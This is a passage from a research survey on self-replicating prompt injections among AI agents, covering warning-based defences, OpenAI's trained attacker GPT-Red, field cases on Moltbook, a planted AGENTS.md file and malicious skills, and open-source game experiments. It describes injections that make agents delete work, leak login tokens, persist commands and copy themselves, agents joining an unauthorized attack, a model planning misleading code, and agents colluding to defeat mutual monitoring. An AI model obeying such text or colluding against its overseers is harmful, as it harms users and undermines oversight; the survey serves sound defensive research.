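The most effective defence in the study, which also took the least effort, was a paragraph added to the default SOUL.md. It explained that some agents carry ideas that try to spread, and told the agent to help stop them by refusing any request that asked it both to do something and to pass the request on to the next agent. A language model wrote the paragraph at the first attempt, and the researchers didn't refine it. None of the action payloads spread past agents that had the paragraph. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the payload from its own SOUL.md.

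The researchers then evolved payloads to defeat the warning, using Haiku agents. The model that wrote the variations could read the failed conversations. After 15 generations and more than 150 payloads, none had spread beyond one hop. The best version of the cryptocurrency payload, whose request to spread was hidden in practical advice, infected the first agent about 5 percent of the time. In a few other cases, the agent performed the action but refused to pass the payload on.

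The search wasn't very sensitive. Each payload normally got three attempts per generation, and one that works 5 percent of the time will fail all three in about 86 percent of cases, so the breeding process had few successes to build on. Papadopoulos and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't give the process any known jailbreaks, which might have led a model to ignore its system prompt.

They have a general reason to expect the warning to hold. In their experiments, a payload died out unless its instruction to spread was explicit and central, and the warning describes exactly that kind of instruction. But it also describes some ordinary work, such as a coding agent asking a colleague to adopt a new file format and tell the others. Large teams of agents depend on such messages, so applying the warning literally could interfere with their work.

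### Why written rules did better than against AgentWorm

The most effective written rules only reduced AgentWorm's success rate from 65 to 37 percent. Suppose the worm has an R of 3 in an undefended population. If every agent had rules that protected as well as those did, R would fall to about 1.7, and the worm would keep spreading. A warning that makes agents fully immune would stop the worm once slightly more than two thirds of the agents had received the warning.

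The reason could be the models tested. The attempt to breed payloads that got around the warning used only Haiku, while the AgentWorm trials included MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Haiku wasn't simply resistant, since the original payloads infected it when it had no warning, but it may apply a warning more consistently than other models do. The two sets of results can't show how MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5 would have responded to the same warning paragraph. The scoring probably isn't the reason, since a trial of AgentWorm counted as a success only if the harmful instruction also worked.

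Another possible reason is that AgentWorm relied on false authority while the mind viruses relied on argument, although several of them also posed as standard procedures, which makes the contrast less clear. An agent may mistake an order for its owner's wishes, but it can more easily recognise a stranger's argument as an attempt to persuade it. The apparent source did matter in the social-network test, where agents became more suspicious of the same payloads when the scaffold described the sender differently. But the researchers tested the change of source and the warning separately, so a warning might still fail against a message that seems to come from the owner.

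It could also matter whether the payload arrives through something the agent already trusts. AgentWorm did best when it arrived in a skill. The mind viruses arrived only as messages, so the warning was never tested against a payload from a trusted source such as a skill. No agent started with both the warning and the payload in its SOUL.md, either. The table of failed transmissions shows that an agent is more likely to spread a payload that is in its SOUL.md, but not which text the agent would follow if both were there. Some infected agents removed the payload after talking to a warned agent, which suggests that the influence a payload gains from being in SOUL.md can be overcome.

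So the data can separate the effect of the warning from Haiku's ordinary resistance, but not the other explanations from one another. Another, simpler difference is that the rules used against AgentWorm came from advice that OpenClaw users had published, whereas the researchers had the warning written for this one threat. Giving the same warning to AgentWorm's targets, on each of its three routes, would be an inexpensive way to test how much the wording matters.

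### Influence without a request

Warning agents about requests to pass something on doesn't help when an influence spreads without such a request. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Weckbecker and colleagues, *Thought Virus*, in which agents developed a preference for a particular animal after harmless conversations containing specially selected words. The study builds on subliminal learning, the discovery that a language model can pass a trait to another model through data that doesn't appear to mention the trait. Neither agent notices the influence, so a model can't spot it by reading more carefully. However, a preference for an animal is much simpler than an instruction to edit a file, and the agents spread a tendency rather than copying a fixed text.

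In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), Peigne-Lefebvre and colleagues studied a more conventional case, in which a malicious instruction spread through a small group of agents running a simulated chemical plant. The agents had few tools, so the experiment is better evidence of whether agents believe each other than of what an infected agent could do. The study also considered how much security measures reduce collaboration, and the same question applies to the warning in *Mind Viruses*.

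### OpenAI's trained attacker

A general-purpose model with no special training in attacks bred the mind viruses. OpenAI trains models to attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looked for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. A successor, GPT-Red, appeared in July 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains the training, which pits the attacker against a group of defending models:

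1. GPT-Red receives a scenario and control over one part of it, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool.
2. It writes an injection, observes how the defending model responds and tries again.
3. It earns a reward if the injection works. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task.
4. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

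Rewarding the defender for finishing the task matters because a model could otherwise learn to resist injections by refusing to do anything. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that when GPT-Red found a new kind of attack, it tried many versions to see which worked best in a given scenario.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios it had not been trained on. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of them, and the human testers did so in 13 percent. GPT-Red also developed attacks against a simulated copy of an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then used them to get the real agent to sell expensive goods for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

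### Injections that copy themselves into emails and files

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its models were vulnerable to what it called self-replicating prompt injections. It had come across them in June, while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. It then trained attackers to seek self-replication. Their goal included getting a model to repeat the injection in an output that others could see. The fullest press account is CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026).

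In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. The email contains hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and, under a clerical pretext, to include the whole incoming message. The assistant does both, so its reply contains the injection. If the trainer's office also uses an assistant, that assistant may do the same.

Another injection was in a dataset that a user wanted turned into a spreadsheet. It imitated a system warning, and the model deleted the report it was working on and copied the whole attack into a file. In the third example, a series of apparently relevant messages in Slack, a workplace chat program, gradually led the model away from its task. It eventually sent tokens of appreciation to a recipient the attacker had chosen and forwarded the injected message. OpenAI calls this attack multi-hop, but each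 hop is another item that the same agent reads, not a transfer between agents. *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026) also lists comments in program code among the places where injections can copy themselves.

According to CBINEWS, a smaller attacker built on GPT-5.4-mini, of the same type as GPT-Red, found the email and file attacks. Its target was also GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, found the Slack attack and used it on another copy of GPT-5.5. Headlines instead credited GPT-Red itself with the attacks. Because a general model with a coding scaffold found the Slack attack, an attacker would probably not need access to GPT-Red.

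OpenAI saw no sign of such injections in real security incidents or anywhere else outside training. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI observed no effects beyond the simulated tools used in the tests. The examples show agents reading an injection, obeying it and writing it out again. In the email example, the fourth step, in which another agent reads the copy and is infected, is an inference. CBINEWS gives no success rates, so the disclosure can't be used to estimate R.

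The warning from *Mind Viruses* might also fail against the email attack. Papadopoulos and colleagues expected successful payloads to include an explicit aim of spreading. This payload contains only an instruction to quote the incoming message, which many email programs do by default, and doesn't mention other agents, so a warned assistant might not find it suspicious. A detector that compares outgoing text with incoming text, as the Virtual Donkey does, would find the copy but would have difficulty distinguishing it from an ordinary quoted reply.

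### Training against copying

OpenAI is responding by including self-replication among the goals that GPT-Red pursues while training future models. It expects those models to be more resistant to such injections because they will have been exposed to them before release. CBINEWS suggests that the training might instead teach models to carry out attacks less visibly, but offers no evidence. Cross reports that outside commentators also recommend limiting which agents have tools that can write or send anything.

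Results for other injections give some idea of what to expect. OpenAI reports that one type, which inserts false entries into a model's private reasoning, worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections.

Agent worms use indirect injections, for which the reported success rates are higher. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates of 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna, the three versions of GPT-5.6. If a self-replicating injection succeeded against Sol at the same rate and every success produced a working copy, each infected agent would need to reach about 27 uninfected agents for the worm to keep spreading. Few private emails reach that many assistants, but a message to a company mailing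 list could.

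## What has been seen outside laboratories, to December 2026

To confirm that a self-replicating prompt has spread in real use, an investigator would need evidence that one agent obeyed the prompt and passed on a copy, and that a second agent then obeyed that copy. Logs from a single machine can document what the first agent did, but the second agent usually belongs to someone else, so its logs are harder to get.

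### Hidden instructions on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, is the easiest place to look because its posts are public. It opened in late January 2026, and people can post only through an agent. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues counted 27,269 agents, 137,000 posts and 345,000 comments over nine days. By default, each connected agent visits the site every 30 minutes to read and react to posts, so a popular post enters many agents' contexts without any owner asking for it.

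Riegler and Gautam (2026) report in *Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* that 2.6 percent of posts from the site's first days contained hidden instructions for agents. The two researchers, at the Norwegian institute Simula, collected 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January, a little under half of all the posts on the site at the time. They classed 506 as prompt injection but don't explain how they identified them.

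A single account wrote 60 of the 506 posts, 59 of them duplicates. The account posted these copies itself, so they aren't evidence of self-replication. The one example that Riegler and Gautam print is a request for agents to upvote the post and follow another account. An agent that obeyed would have helped more agents see the post but would not have reposted the text.

Riegler and Gautam describe no post that got its readers to copy it, but their analysis could have missed one. They list duplicates by account, whereas a self-replicating prompt would appear as the same or nearly the same text under many accounts.

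The *Risk Assessment Report* also didn't measure how many agents obeyed. Its abstract calls manipulation between agents "both effective and scalable", on the grounds that one account was responsible for most of it. That account wrote 17 of the 28 comments containing commands for other agents to run, which shows that it was persistent but not that other agents obeyed it. Riegler says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the manipulative agents were following instructions and had not come up with the behaviour themselves.

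*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a later analysis of a larger collection, puts the share of injection attempts at about 10 percent. Like the earlier figure, this one measures attempts, though the two studies may have counted different things.

### A test on the live site

The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* describes how researchers at the security company Zenity Labs published posts on Moltbook with links to a website they controlled. Within a week, more than 1,000 separate agent endpoints, or connections, had visited the website about 1,600 times from over 70 countries.

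The website only recorded visits, so the test shows that many agents would open a stranger's link, but not that they would follow instructions on the page. AgentWorm's web route also requires the agent to copy the page into its own instruction file, which is a much larger step than opening a link.

In separate laboratory tests, agents running on GPT-5.2 and Claude models mostly ignored simple injections. Posts that told a story were more effective, especially if they ended with an open question and mentioned topics such as skills or heartbeats, which the agents' own files also discuss. On the live site, the researchers promoted their posts by running several accounts and coordinating upvotes.

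Other agents then began to publish variations of the posts. This is the closest to a complete cycle that anyone has documented on a live network, but The Decoder doesn't report whether the variations kept the link or whether other agents followed it. The agents may have been writing about a popular subject. Owners can also order their agents to publish an exact text, so a repost may not be the agent's own decision. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw payloads fade in a similar way on their private imitation of Moltbook.

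Agents can also take up each other's goals without an attacker planting any text. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test improvised a message board, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that had doubts about running unauthorized code but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. Other agents refused to take part. The messages were mostly questions, assignments and shared discoveries, and neither account identifies one that replicated itself.

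### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In late October 2026, the security company Forever Security stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious software package. The agent was following instructions in an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). The attacker had written the file for OpenAI's Codex and disguised it as ordinary engineering guidelines.

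The attack exploits a mismatch between what browsers and agents treat as safe. A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking the user. Operating systems warn users before a downloaded program runs, but not before an agent reads a downloaded text file. If the user then starts a coding agent in that folder, the agent may treat the file as instructions for the project.

Forever's researchers tested the file on Codex, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious package. Codex ran the program in more than 90 percent of attempts. It also changed its own settings for the whole computer so that the attacker's command would run in every later session, in any project.

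Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different file. In about half of attempts, that file led Claude Code to send the user's login token to a server the researchers controlled.

None of the published accounts mentions an instruction to copy the file into other folders or send it to anyone. Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser picked it up from a compromised website. Another agent could in principle have put it there, but there is no evidence that one did.

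Many agents could read a planted file of this kind. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of Forever's customers start an agent in the Downloads folder at least occasionally, and that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times on their machines. Forever, which sells protection against such attacks, supplied both these numbers and the success rates. According to Clubic, the news site Bleeping Computer confirmed that a web page could save a harmless file to the folder, but the account of what happened on the customer's machine comes only from Forever.

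### Skills and tool servers

Attackers have also been publishing malicious skills. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group OpenSourceMalware had found 14 fake cryptocurrency trading skills uploaded within days to ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. One reached the front page and tricked users into pasting a command that downloaded harmful scripts. That attack did not require an agent to obey any instructions.

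By the autumn, some malicious skills were aimed at the agents themselves. The security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including skills and MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. An attacker can hide instructions in the description of a tool, which is called tool poisoning. Infosecurity Magazine gives these results for the components that Ox flagged as suspicious:

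| Found in flagged components | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

Forty-four percent of the flagged skills contained instructions for agents to send data out. These percentages are shares of only the skills and servers that Ox flagged. Without the number flagged, we can't tell how likely an owner is to come across one. Ox sells security products, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

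Another of Ox's findings is weak evidence against self-replication. If a worm had written itself into existing tool servers, their earlier versions should be clean. Ox found that 82 percent of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version it observed, which suggests that their publishers included the harmful content from the start. However, Ox may have first seen some servers after they changed, and the finding does not settle the question for skills.

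### Has an agent worm occurred in the wild?

No public report up to December 2026 confirms that a self-replicating prompt has spread between agents in real use. The "AI worms" in October's headlines were a different threat. The documented cases stop at different points in the cycle:

| Case | Read by an agent | Obeyed | Stored | Passed on to another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions on Moltbook | Very likely | Not measured | On the site, by the attackers | No known case |
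| Zenity's posts on Moltbook (a test) | Yes | Agents opened a link | Unknown | Agents posted variations, with unknown effect |
| Message board in the Hugging Face incident | Yes | Often | On the board | Goals and discoveries, but no known self-copying text |
| AGENTS.md file on a customer's machine | Yes | Yes, until Forever blocked it | In the agent's settings, in later tests | No known case |
| Skills and servers that Ox flagged | Unknown | Unknown | In the published components | No known case |

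The most likely explanations are that agents have few useful connections to each other and that attackers can usually get what they want without a worm.

Moltbook works more like a broadcaster than a chain of conversations. The average post in the data from Zhang and colleagues received about 2.5 comments, while Zenity's researchers found posts that stayed at the top of the site for more than 17 days. A text near the top can reach thousands of agents, but if one of them copies it into a new post, few others may see the copy. Suppose a leading post infects 1,000 agents, and each of them infects 0.05 others on average. The next round would have 50 new infections, and the one after that two or three. This would look like a large outbreak, but almost all the infections would come directly from the original post.

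Agents elsewhere often have even fewer ways to reach one another. A coding agent may work on only one developer's projects, and an email assistant's owner may read its drafts before sending them. This could change quickly if companies connect their agents to those of customers and suppliers.

Attackers can profit without text that copies itself. The attacker behind the AGENTS.md file needed only one agent to install a package, and a skill that steals data can do so on the first machine it reaches. Someone who can publish a skill on a popular marketplace can already reach many victims. Making the text copy itself would add work, and every copy would be another chance for someone to notice it.

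A lack of profit can't be the whole explanation, however. About 19 percent of the posts in Riegler and Gautam's sample concerned cryptocurrency, and someone promoting a new coin would benefit if every reader reposted the advertisement. People also write viruses without expecting to earn anything, as Fred Cohen did. Someone has probably tried to release a self-replicating prompt.

Some attempts may have failed because models resisted them. The agents in Zenity's laboratory tests mostly ignored simple injections, and OpenAI reports low success rates against GPT-5.6. But the trials of AgentWorm and of the planted AGENTS.md file showed that resistance depends heavily on the model and on where the text appears. Enough agents are probably still vulnerable for a well-designed worm to spread if it could reach them.

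Small outbreaks may also have escaped notice. Forever looked into the AGENTS.md file because the agent tried to install a package already known to be malicious. An agent that merely copied a paragraph into an email would not have prompted that investigation. Even files that carry conventional attacks can go undetected at first. Google Cloud describes a malicious configuration file for a coding tool, linked to a known group of attackers, that security programs missed for several days.

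Researchers can't search private mailboxes and company chats for copied text. An outbreak there with a reproduction number below 1 could infect a few dozen agents and die out without anyone recognizing it. One with a reproduction number well above 1 would be harder to miss, because it would keep reaching new owners' agents, and some owners check what their agents write. The lack of any confirmed case is good evidence against a large outbreak but only weak evidence against small ones. Moltbook is easier to check because Riegler and Gautam have published their archive of its posts, which anyone can search for similar instructions that spread from one account to another.

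## 2025 and 2026: language models play games with visible source code

Researchers have tested a simple form of mutual inspection, in which language models write programs that play a game and each side can see the other's program.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament, held in 2013 without language models, in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code was so hard that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

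### Predicting what a program will do

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first measured how well language models understand such programs. They took 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the programs to get the right answers.

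OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, predicted correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Mistral Small, a smaller open model, scored 40 percent when it had to answer at once and 80 percent when it could reason first. Programs that use random numbers were harder to predict.

The researchers repeated the test after removing comments and the names of the strategies, and again after replacing almost every other name with a meaningless string. o4-mini still scored 88 and 84 percent, so it must have relied mainly on what the code does. But the original names and comments were accurate, so the test doesn't show how a model would handle a comment that misdescribes the code.

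### What the models saw before they wrote

Both players in each game were copies of the open model Kimi K2. One game was ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid and collect coins. A player earns 1 point for collecting a coin of either colour, but loses 2 points whenever the rival takes a coin of the player's own colour. Players cooperate by collecting only their own colour.

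Each pair played ten games in a row and could rewrite their programs between games. A player produced each program in four steps:

1. The model received the rules, an objective, the history of earlier games and the rival's program from the previous game. Before the first game, it had no earlier program to read.
2. It wrote a strategy in plain English, which the rival never saw.
3. In response to a second prompt, it turned the strategy into a Python program without comments.
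4. The finished program played the game. It received the rival's current program as a piece of text, along with its own, and returned one move at a time.

The researchers gave each player one of three objectives. Selfish players tried only to maximize their score. Cooperative players also tried to maximize their score, but were told to cooperate whenever possible and to avoid deceiving or harming the rival. Deceptive players could mislead the rival through their code's logic or presentation.

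### Cooperative, selfish and deceptive programs

All three types generally scored best against cooperative players. Selfish and deceptive players took only moderate advantage of cooperative ones. Deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents, although the researchers had encouraged them to cheat.

Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs by comparing each one with the rival's previous program. Cooperative players mostly wrote defences against that program, and they also copied its logic more than the other players did. Deceptive players made the most attempts to exploit a weakness and were the only ones to use feints more than rarely. Selfish players mixed defence and exploitation.

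In the prisoner's dilemma, programs became simpler from game to game as the players settled on variants of tit for tat. Programs for the Coin Game became more complicated, because a good one has to plan a route and predict its rival's.

Before the ninth Coin Game of its run, one deceptive player worked out that its rival's program was completely predictable. It planned to simulate the rival's reply to each of its own possible moves and choose the best move. To hide this, it planned to add a decoy function that would never run and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved simple rule. It also planned to copy two of the rival's functions word for word so that the code would look harmless and familiar.

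The finished program runs the simulation but contains neither the decoy nor the comment, perhaps partly because comments were banned in the third step. The case shows that a model will plan a misleading comment when its objective allows deception, but it does not show whether such a comment would have fooled the rival.

### Which objective spreads

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then asked which type of player would take over a population. They used replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which successful types become more common:

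rate of change of a type's share = its share × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff)

In the Coin Game, selfish players took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive players, depending on its starting mix. The researchers suggest that cooperation does well in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like tit for tat are easy to write as programs. All the payoffs came from one model, so a different model might produce different winners.

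### Recognizing a similar program

In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write a looser clique program that would cooperate with similar programs as well as exact copies. The model wrote both programs in each pair independently, and each pair played 20 rounds.

Across ten pairs, the programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their 400 moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 moves, so almost all the defections came from pairs that had not yet established cooperation.

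This is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems, because the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat if the analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that did only that would cooperate throughout, even if neither looked at the other's code.

### Outcomes that a computer has checked

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which players choose from a fixed library of short programs. No language model plays, and the researchers prove what each pair of programs would do. Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of formal mathematics, but readers don't have to trust the models because Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step, checked the result.

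The main library has eight programs. One always cooperates and one always defects. Four simulate the opponent against simple test programs. The last two search for proofs up to a maximum length:

- DupocBot, a version of FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.
- CupodBot defects if it finds a proof that the opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates.

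What these two do when they meet was an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system by swapping the two actions:

1. If someone exchanges "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot, the result is CupodBot.
2. The axioms treat the two actions alike, so the same exchange turns any valid proof into another valid proof of equal length. Either both programs find the proof they want, or neither does.
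3. If both succeed, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. But then DupocBot has proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is false, and the system proves only true statements.
4. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates, and the more trusting program loses.

In an extended library of twelve programs, the researchers settled 69 of the 78 pairings. The other nine depend on an unsolved question about how long it takes to prove that a search has failed. For example, a program called DBot runs its opponent against a constant defector and does the opposite of what the opponent does. DupocBot defects against a constant defector, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. To discover this, DupocBot would have to prove that its own search against the defector fails, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within the limit. The researchers assumed that it does not, then repeated their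 analysis with the opposite assumption.

With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the equilibria of the eight-program library fall into three groups:

| | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 0% | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot at least one time in nine. Full defection is also an equilibrium, but when the researchers applied replicator dynamics to 1,000 random starting populations, all of them reached full cooperation. Under the opposite assumption about the unsolved question, 959 did.

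### Seeing only part of a program

Real agents rarely have complete access to each other. An agent may know only which company built the other, or be able to ask it questions without seeing its prompt. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces, with the highest going to the true opponent and programs similar to it.

Each program also has a level of caution, which is the minimum total probability it must assign to opponents it would cooperate with before it cooperates. Suppose DupocBot assigns a 60 percent probability to facing another DupocBot, 25 percent to a tit-for-tat program and 15 percent to a constant defector. It would cooperate with the first two, which have a combined probability of 85 percent, so it cooperates if its caution is 80 percent and defects if it is 90 percent.

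The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. Zero means that a program learns nothing, and 100 percent means that it learns exactly which program it faces. They measured similarity between programs in two ways, by behaviour and by code. This table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium:

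| Caution | Similarity by behaviour | Similarity by code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 60% | 29% | 20% |
| 70% | 44% | 37% |
| 80% | 48% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The change at these thresholds is abrupt. With 80 percent caution and similarity by behaviour, every equilibrium at 47 percent transparency has full defection. At 48 percent, full cooperation becomes possible and every simulated population reaches it. Under the opposite assumption about the unsolved question, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

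According to a theorem in the same study, information doesn't help if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees.

1. Take any equilibrium. Row can switch to a program that looks the same to Column but makes Row's best move.
2. Column's program receives the same information as before, so it makes the same move.
3. Since Row can't gain by switching in an equilibrium, Row must already have been making its best move. The same holds for Column.
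4. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best move is always to defect, so both defect.

The same reasoning should apply to disclosed prompts. If an agent can show its partner one prompt and run on another, reading the disclosed prompt gives the partner no reason to cooperate.

### When cooperation is collusion

Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about agents that cooperate when they should not. Suppose a company has two agents check each other's work and report any cheating. If each gains by reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they cooperate, both stay silent and the company's check fails.

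On this reading, the results are a warning that agents may collude more when they know more about each other. The researchers suggest that developers should control what agents can learn about one another. They cite the attack on Hugging Face, in which some OpenAI agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, apparently against their individual interests.

The study gives no direct evidence that language models would behave this way. Its programs have fixed rules and at most twelve possible opponents, while a language model's behaviour is much harder to predict from what it discloses. But the study identifies a risk of mutual inspection unrelated to worms, since agents that can use inspection to keep a fair bargain can also use it to cheat a third party.

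### Strategies in plain language

Glass's experiment is the closest to mutual inspection of prompts. Its players submit short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units of money and either splits them equally or keeps everything. A language model receives the rules and both players' documents, and applies the dictator's document to choose "share" or "take". The experiment pairs every document with every other, and with itself, in both roles.

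The nine documents in the main tournament ranged from always sharing to always taking. The winner, Mirror, shares only with players that would share with it:

| Document | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those that would share with me | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those that share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
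| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

The other four scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Conditional sharing benefits players in this game because Glass assumes that a player values the first 30 units far more than the next 30, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 with 78, so the results depended little on which model did the reading. The models disagreed on borderline cases, such as whether a rule counted as reciprocal.

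When Mirror meets a copy of itself, both "share" and "take" are consistent with the rule, since each copy does whatever the other does. FairBot's designers needed Löb's theorem to settle the equivalent question, but here the language model simply chose "share". Glass attributes this choice to the model's disposition, so a different model could in principle choose "take".

Chivalry's document tells the model to use the recipient's strategy as if playing against someone who always shares. To reach a decision, the model therefore has to follow the other player's text, at least hypothetically. Safety filters blocked Claude Fable 5 in 8 of the 17 decisions that involved this document, and an older Claude model made those 8 decisions instead. Glass calls these blocks false alarms. If agents used such filters when inspecting each other's prompts, some honest partners would be unable to show theirs.

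Unlike an agent's prompt, these documents are short and cover a single decision, and the model that reads them has no memory or other task. The game also guarantees that the document a player discloses is the one that determines its decision. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), language-model agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and in some conditions knew the opponent's personality, which reveals much less than a full prompt. Mutual inspection of prompts has been proposed, but no published experiment appears to have had working agents read each other's actual prompts before deciding whether to cooperate.

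### Who does the reading

These experiments put different readers in front of the rival's text:

| Experiment | What reads the rival's text | What the reader produces | Could a comment influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, between games | A language model | A strategy and a new program | Yes |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, during a game | The finished program | A move | Only if the program looks at the wording |
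| Duclaux and colleagues | A program from the library | "Cooperate" or "defect" | No, because the programs have no comments |
| Glass | A language model | "Share" or "take" | Yes, since the whole document is free text |

A program in the second row might search for particular words. The prompt for similarity-based programs suggested counting how often "cooperate" and "defect" appear in the rival's code. A rival could mislead such a program by including the right word in text that never runs. The worst result would be a bad move, because the program can't switch to a new task.

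A language model reads the code in the first row as part of its prompt, so a comment in that code can act as an instruction. The ban on comments removed the most obvious place for an instruction, but programs also contain names and quoted text, which the next model reads. That model then writes a strategy, which becomes the prompt for the step that produces its program, and the rival reads this program before the next game.

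Neither Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner nor Duclaux and colleagues tested whether an instruction hidden in a program could take control of the model reading it. They came closest when they removed honest comments in the prediction test and recorded the deceptive player's plan for a false comment.

As the games went on, the models also took over most of the reading of the rival's code from their programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that the finished programs used the rival's code most in the first game, when the models had not yet seen any of it, and much less afterwards. Yet GPT-4o judged that only about 10 percent of the later programs showed no reaction to the rival's previous program.

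## How mutual inspection could carry a self-replicating prompt

A self-replicating prompt spreads in four steps: an agent reads the payload, treats something in it as an instruction, puts the text somewhere a later partner will look, and that partner reads the copy. If agents inspected each other's prompts before making a deal, the first and last steps would happen without any effort from an attacker, because each agent would read the disclosed prompt of every partner it considered. The second and third steps would still have to succeed for the prompt to spread.

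No published work appears to make this argument from start to finish, but researchers have demonstrated several parts of it separately:

1. *An agent can show its prompt to another agent.* This is demonstrated. In *Just Ask* (2026), researchers asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for its system prompt, and it disclosed 6,973 tokens of instructions. When they told it to get prompts out of others, it persuaded its own subagents, the helpers it delegates work to, to disclose theirs.
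2. *A model that reads another agent's text may obey an instruction in it.* The agent worms built since 2024 demonstrate this for messages, documents and web pages. It is an inference that a model would also obey an instruction in a prompt it was reading in order to judge a partner.
3. *The reader changes text that it will later disclose.* This is demonstrated in part. AgentWorm got agents to edit their own instruction files, but no one has tested whether a prompt disclosed for inspection can do the same.
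4. *The next partner reads the changed text.* This is inferred, though it follows almost directly from the arrangement.
5. *Each infected agent infects more than one other on average.* This is inferred, and there are no measurements to support or refute it.

### A text that cheats and a text that spreads

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, a study of assistants whose users exchange files, notes that an attack stops spreading at any assistant that doesn't store it or doesn't reproduce it in what it writes. Under mutual inspection, a hostile prompt can cheat an agent that reads it in a partner's disclosed prompt, but it spreads only if it ends up in text that the agent later discloses.

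The prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows the difference. Suppose a swindler's prompt contains a text that makes an agent cooperate if it reads the text in another agent's prompt, but defect if the text is in its own. The swindler's agent meets Ben's agent, and later Ben's agent meets Chloe's.

| | Swindler's agent meets Ben's | Ben's agent meets Chloe's |
|---|---|---|
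| Every prompt is honest | 3 each | 3 each |
| Ben's agent obeys the text but doesn't re-disclose it | Swindler 5, Ben 0 | 3 each |
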